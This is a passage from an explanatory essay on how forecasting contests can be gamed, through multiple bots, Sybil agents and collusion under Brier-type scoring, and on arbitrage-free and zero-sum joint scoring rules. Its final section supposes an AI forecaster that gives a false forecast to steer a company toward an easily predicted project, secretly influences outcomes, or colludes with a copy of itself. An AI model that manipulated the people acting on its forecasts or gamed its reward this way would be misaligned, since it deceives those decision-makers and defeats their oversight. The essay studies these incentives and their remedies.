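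Scoring forecasts at a single moment causes a different problem if rivals can see them beforehand. An entrant could publish a misleading forecast, wait for others to move towards it, and correct it just before the deadline without hurting its own score. FutureEval scores only the forecast that stands when a question closes, but rivals can't see earlier forecasts, so a misleading one couldn't influence them.

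An organiser could combine the two approaches by collecting and scoring a hidden forecast from each entrant, then publishing the consensus and scoring a revised forecast. The hidden forecasts would show what each entrant knew independently, and the revisions would let entrants use what the others had found. Revising could take little extra work for AI systems, since the bot would only need to be run again.

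### One operator with several bots

Even when forecasts are hidden, an operator knows its own bots' forecasts and can enter bots that forecast different outcomes. In the earlier contest, where all 100 questions depended on one election, a gambler who reported 100% on every question won half the time. An operator who enters one bot that does this and another that reports 0% on every question always wins against honest rivals, even without knowing anything about the election.

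Prizes that grow with the square of a positive score also reward entering two bots with opposite forecasts. In the one-question example, suppose many rivals all report 60%. An operator with one bot can expect a prize of at most 0.052. If the first bot reports 0% and a second reports 100%, the expected total rises to about 0.067, and one of the two always wins a prize.

The operator can also use a spare bot to lower the field's average, and loses no money when that bot's score is negative. Suppose two entrants have totals of 10 and 5. Prize money is split in proportion to squared totals, so they get 80% and 20%. If the weaker entrant adds a bot that deliberately does badly enough to raise both totals by 5, the totals become 15 and 10, and the weaker entrant's share rises to 31%.

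Rules that pay everyone are even more vulnerable to multiple entries, although they reward honest forecasting in each separate entry. Under the formula that shared $50,000 among 100 entrants in proportion to their scores, a bot that answered 50% to every question received $465. Someone who entered ten such bots would collect about $4,650 without doing any forecasting. Event lotteries have the same weakness, since each extra entry adds another chance of being drawn.

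Organisers therefore limit entries, some more strictly than others. FutureEval allows one prize-eligible bot per user, but a user could enter others that compete only for a place on the leaderboard. In spring, bots named Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut finished second and fifth. Preseen is also the name of a forecasting start-up, but Metaculus' results don't list who ran the two bots, and two strong results are not evidence that someone hedged between them. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) invites people to enter a bot in addition to their own account. A person who did both could give different answers through each entry on the questions that mattered most.

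Foresight Arena lets any Ethereum address register an agent, so an operator can enter as many agents as it likes by creating more addresses. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that limiting each agent to one set of forecasts per round prevents abuse by fake identities, but this doesn't limit how many agents an operator can run. Suppose an operator runs 20 agents with no edge over the market, whose scores vary independently with a standard error of 0.0036 after 350 forecasts. The best of them will score about +0.0067 on average, higher than any agent on the simulated leaderboard. The operator could then advertise that agent's permanent, verifiable record and abandon the other 19.

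Identity checks would not fully solve the problem. One operator can easily make two bots look different. Two developers can also submit nearly identical forecasts because they independently used the same model and template. An organiser could look for pairs of bots that agree on most questions but take opposite sides on a few that decide the ranking. Finding such a pair would justify inspecting the code, but would not prove that the bots were part of a strategy.

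### Collusion between entrants

Separate entrants can cooperate too. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, another believes it has an 80% chance, and an organiser pays each according to a Brier score. They agree to both report 70% and share the money.

| Reports | Total loss if the event happens | Total loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

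The agreement improves their total by 0.02 whatever happens, so they don't need to agree on who is right. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) showed that this kind of guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, is a general problem for both ordinary proper scores and competitive ones that pay entrants relative to each other. Someone who collected forecasts from many people and submitted a suitable common forecast for all of them could be certain of a profit.

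Under a relative score, colluding forecasters gain what the other entrants lose. If the two forecasters are in a field of ten and each score subtracts the average of the other nine, they gain a combined 0.018 or so, and the remaining eight lose the same amount in total. If all ten colluded, their scores would still sum to zero, so the group could not gain.

Averaging two opinions can be good forecasting, and a single developer with two models should do it. But the organiser loses the original 60% and 80% forecasts. It sees two forecasts of 70% and may treat them as independent. An aggregator who extremized them on that basis would publish 84.5%.

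*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, by Neyman and Roughgarden, constructs a family of strictly proper payment rules that prevent arbitrage, which settled a question that had been open for years. Under these rules, a coalition's total payment depends on its members' reports only through their average, so the two forecasters gain nothing by replacing 60% and 80% with 70% and 70%. Changing the average makes the coalition worse off under at least one outcome, so no change can guarantee a profit.

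This protection rules out only a guaranteed profit, so a coalition may still accept some risk for a higher expected payment. It also applies to the sum of the members' payments, but colluders in a contest with a single prize want one of them to finish first. They could spread out their forecasts, as an operator with several bots might, and agree to share the prize.

### Competition when forecasts affect the outcome

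In the cases so far, the forecasters could not change the events they predicted. But a person or company may act on a forecast, and an AI system rewarded for accuracy could then gain by steering that person or company towards whatever outcome is easiest to predict.

Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely each of two projects is to succeed. Project A has an 80% chance and project B has a 1% chance. The company will carry out the one that looks better and then score the system's forecast for that project. If the system's forecasts are honest, the company chooses A and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the system instead gives A no chance, the company chooses B, and the expected loss is about 0.01 because B will almost certainly fail. The company never scores the false forecast for A because it never carries out A. The scoring rule is proper for each project separately, but the system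 can lower its expected loss by steering the company toward the project that is easier to predict.

As a remedy, Hudson (2024) proposes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the company ask two systems for forecasts and score each relative to the other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. When both are honest and have the same information, both score zero whichever project the company chooses. Neither gains from a more predictable outcome, because it would help the rival equally.

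Competition can also expose a false forecast. Suppose both systems say that A has no chance, and the company acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each project. If one system switches to reporting the true chance, 80%, the company chooses A, and the honest system beats its rival by an average of 0.64. If a system claimed that B had a 99% chance, the company would choose B, and that system would then lose heavily to a rival that had said 1%.

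Hudson proves that zero-sum competition removes forecasters' incentive to influence the decision, so the decision-maker can identify the best option. Hudson also proves that only this kind of scoring has this effect. In small simulated environments, training on the zero-sum objective improved both forecasts and decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour that systems had learned earlier.

The argument depends on the two systems having the same information. Suppose one knows that B has a 1% chance of success and the other thinks it has 20%, while both know that A has 80%. The better-informed system expects to win by about 0.036 if the company chooses B and to draw if it chooses A, so it has a reason to steer the company towards B. The same problem arises if a system can secretly affect the event. If it makes the event certain and reports 100% while its rival still reports 70%, it wins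 by 0.09. It would gain nothing if the rival knew what it was doing and also reported 100%.

Running two copies of one model would help equalise their information, but it might also make collusion easier. If both copies say that A has no chance, they tie at zero, and a company that asked only those two would not find out that anything was wrong. The score gives each copy a reason to give a different forecast from the other, but that reason disappears if they also care about something other than the score, such as which project the company carries out.

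The reward must also stay proportional to the score. If the developer keeps only the system that finishes ahead, or gives the winner a reward that grows with the square of its lead, two honest systems with the same beliefs again have a reason to gamble.
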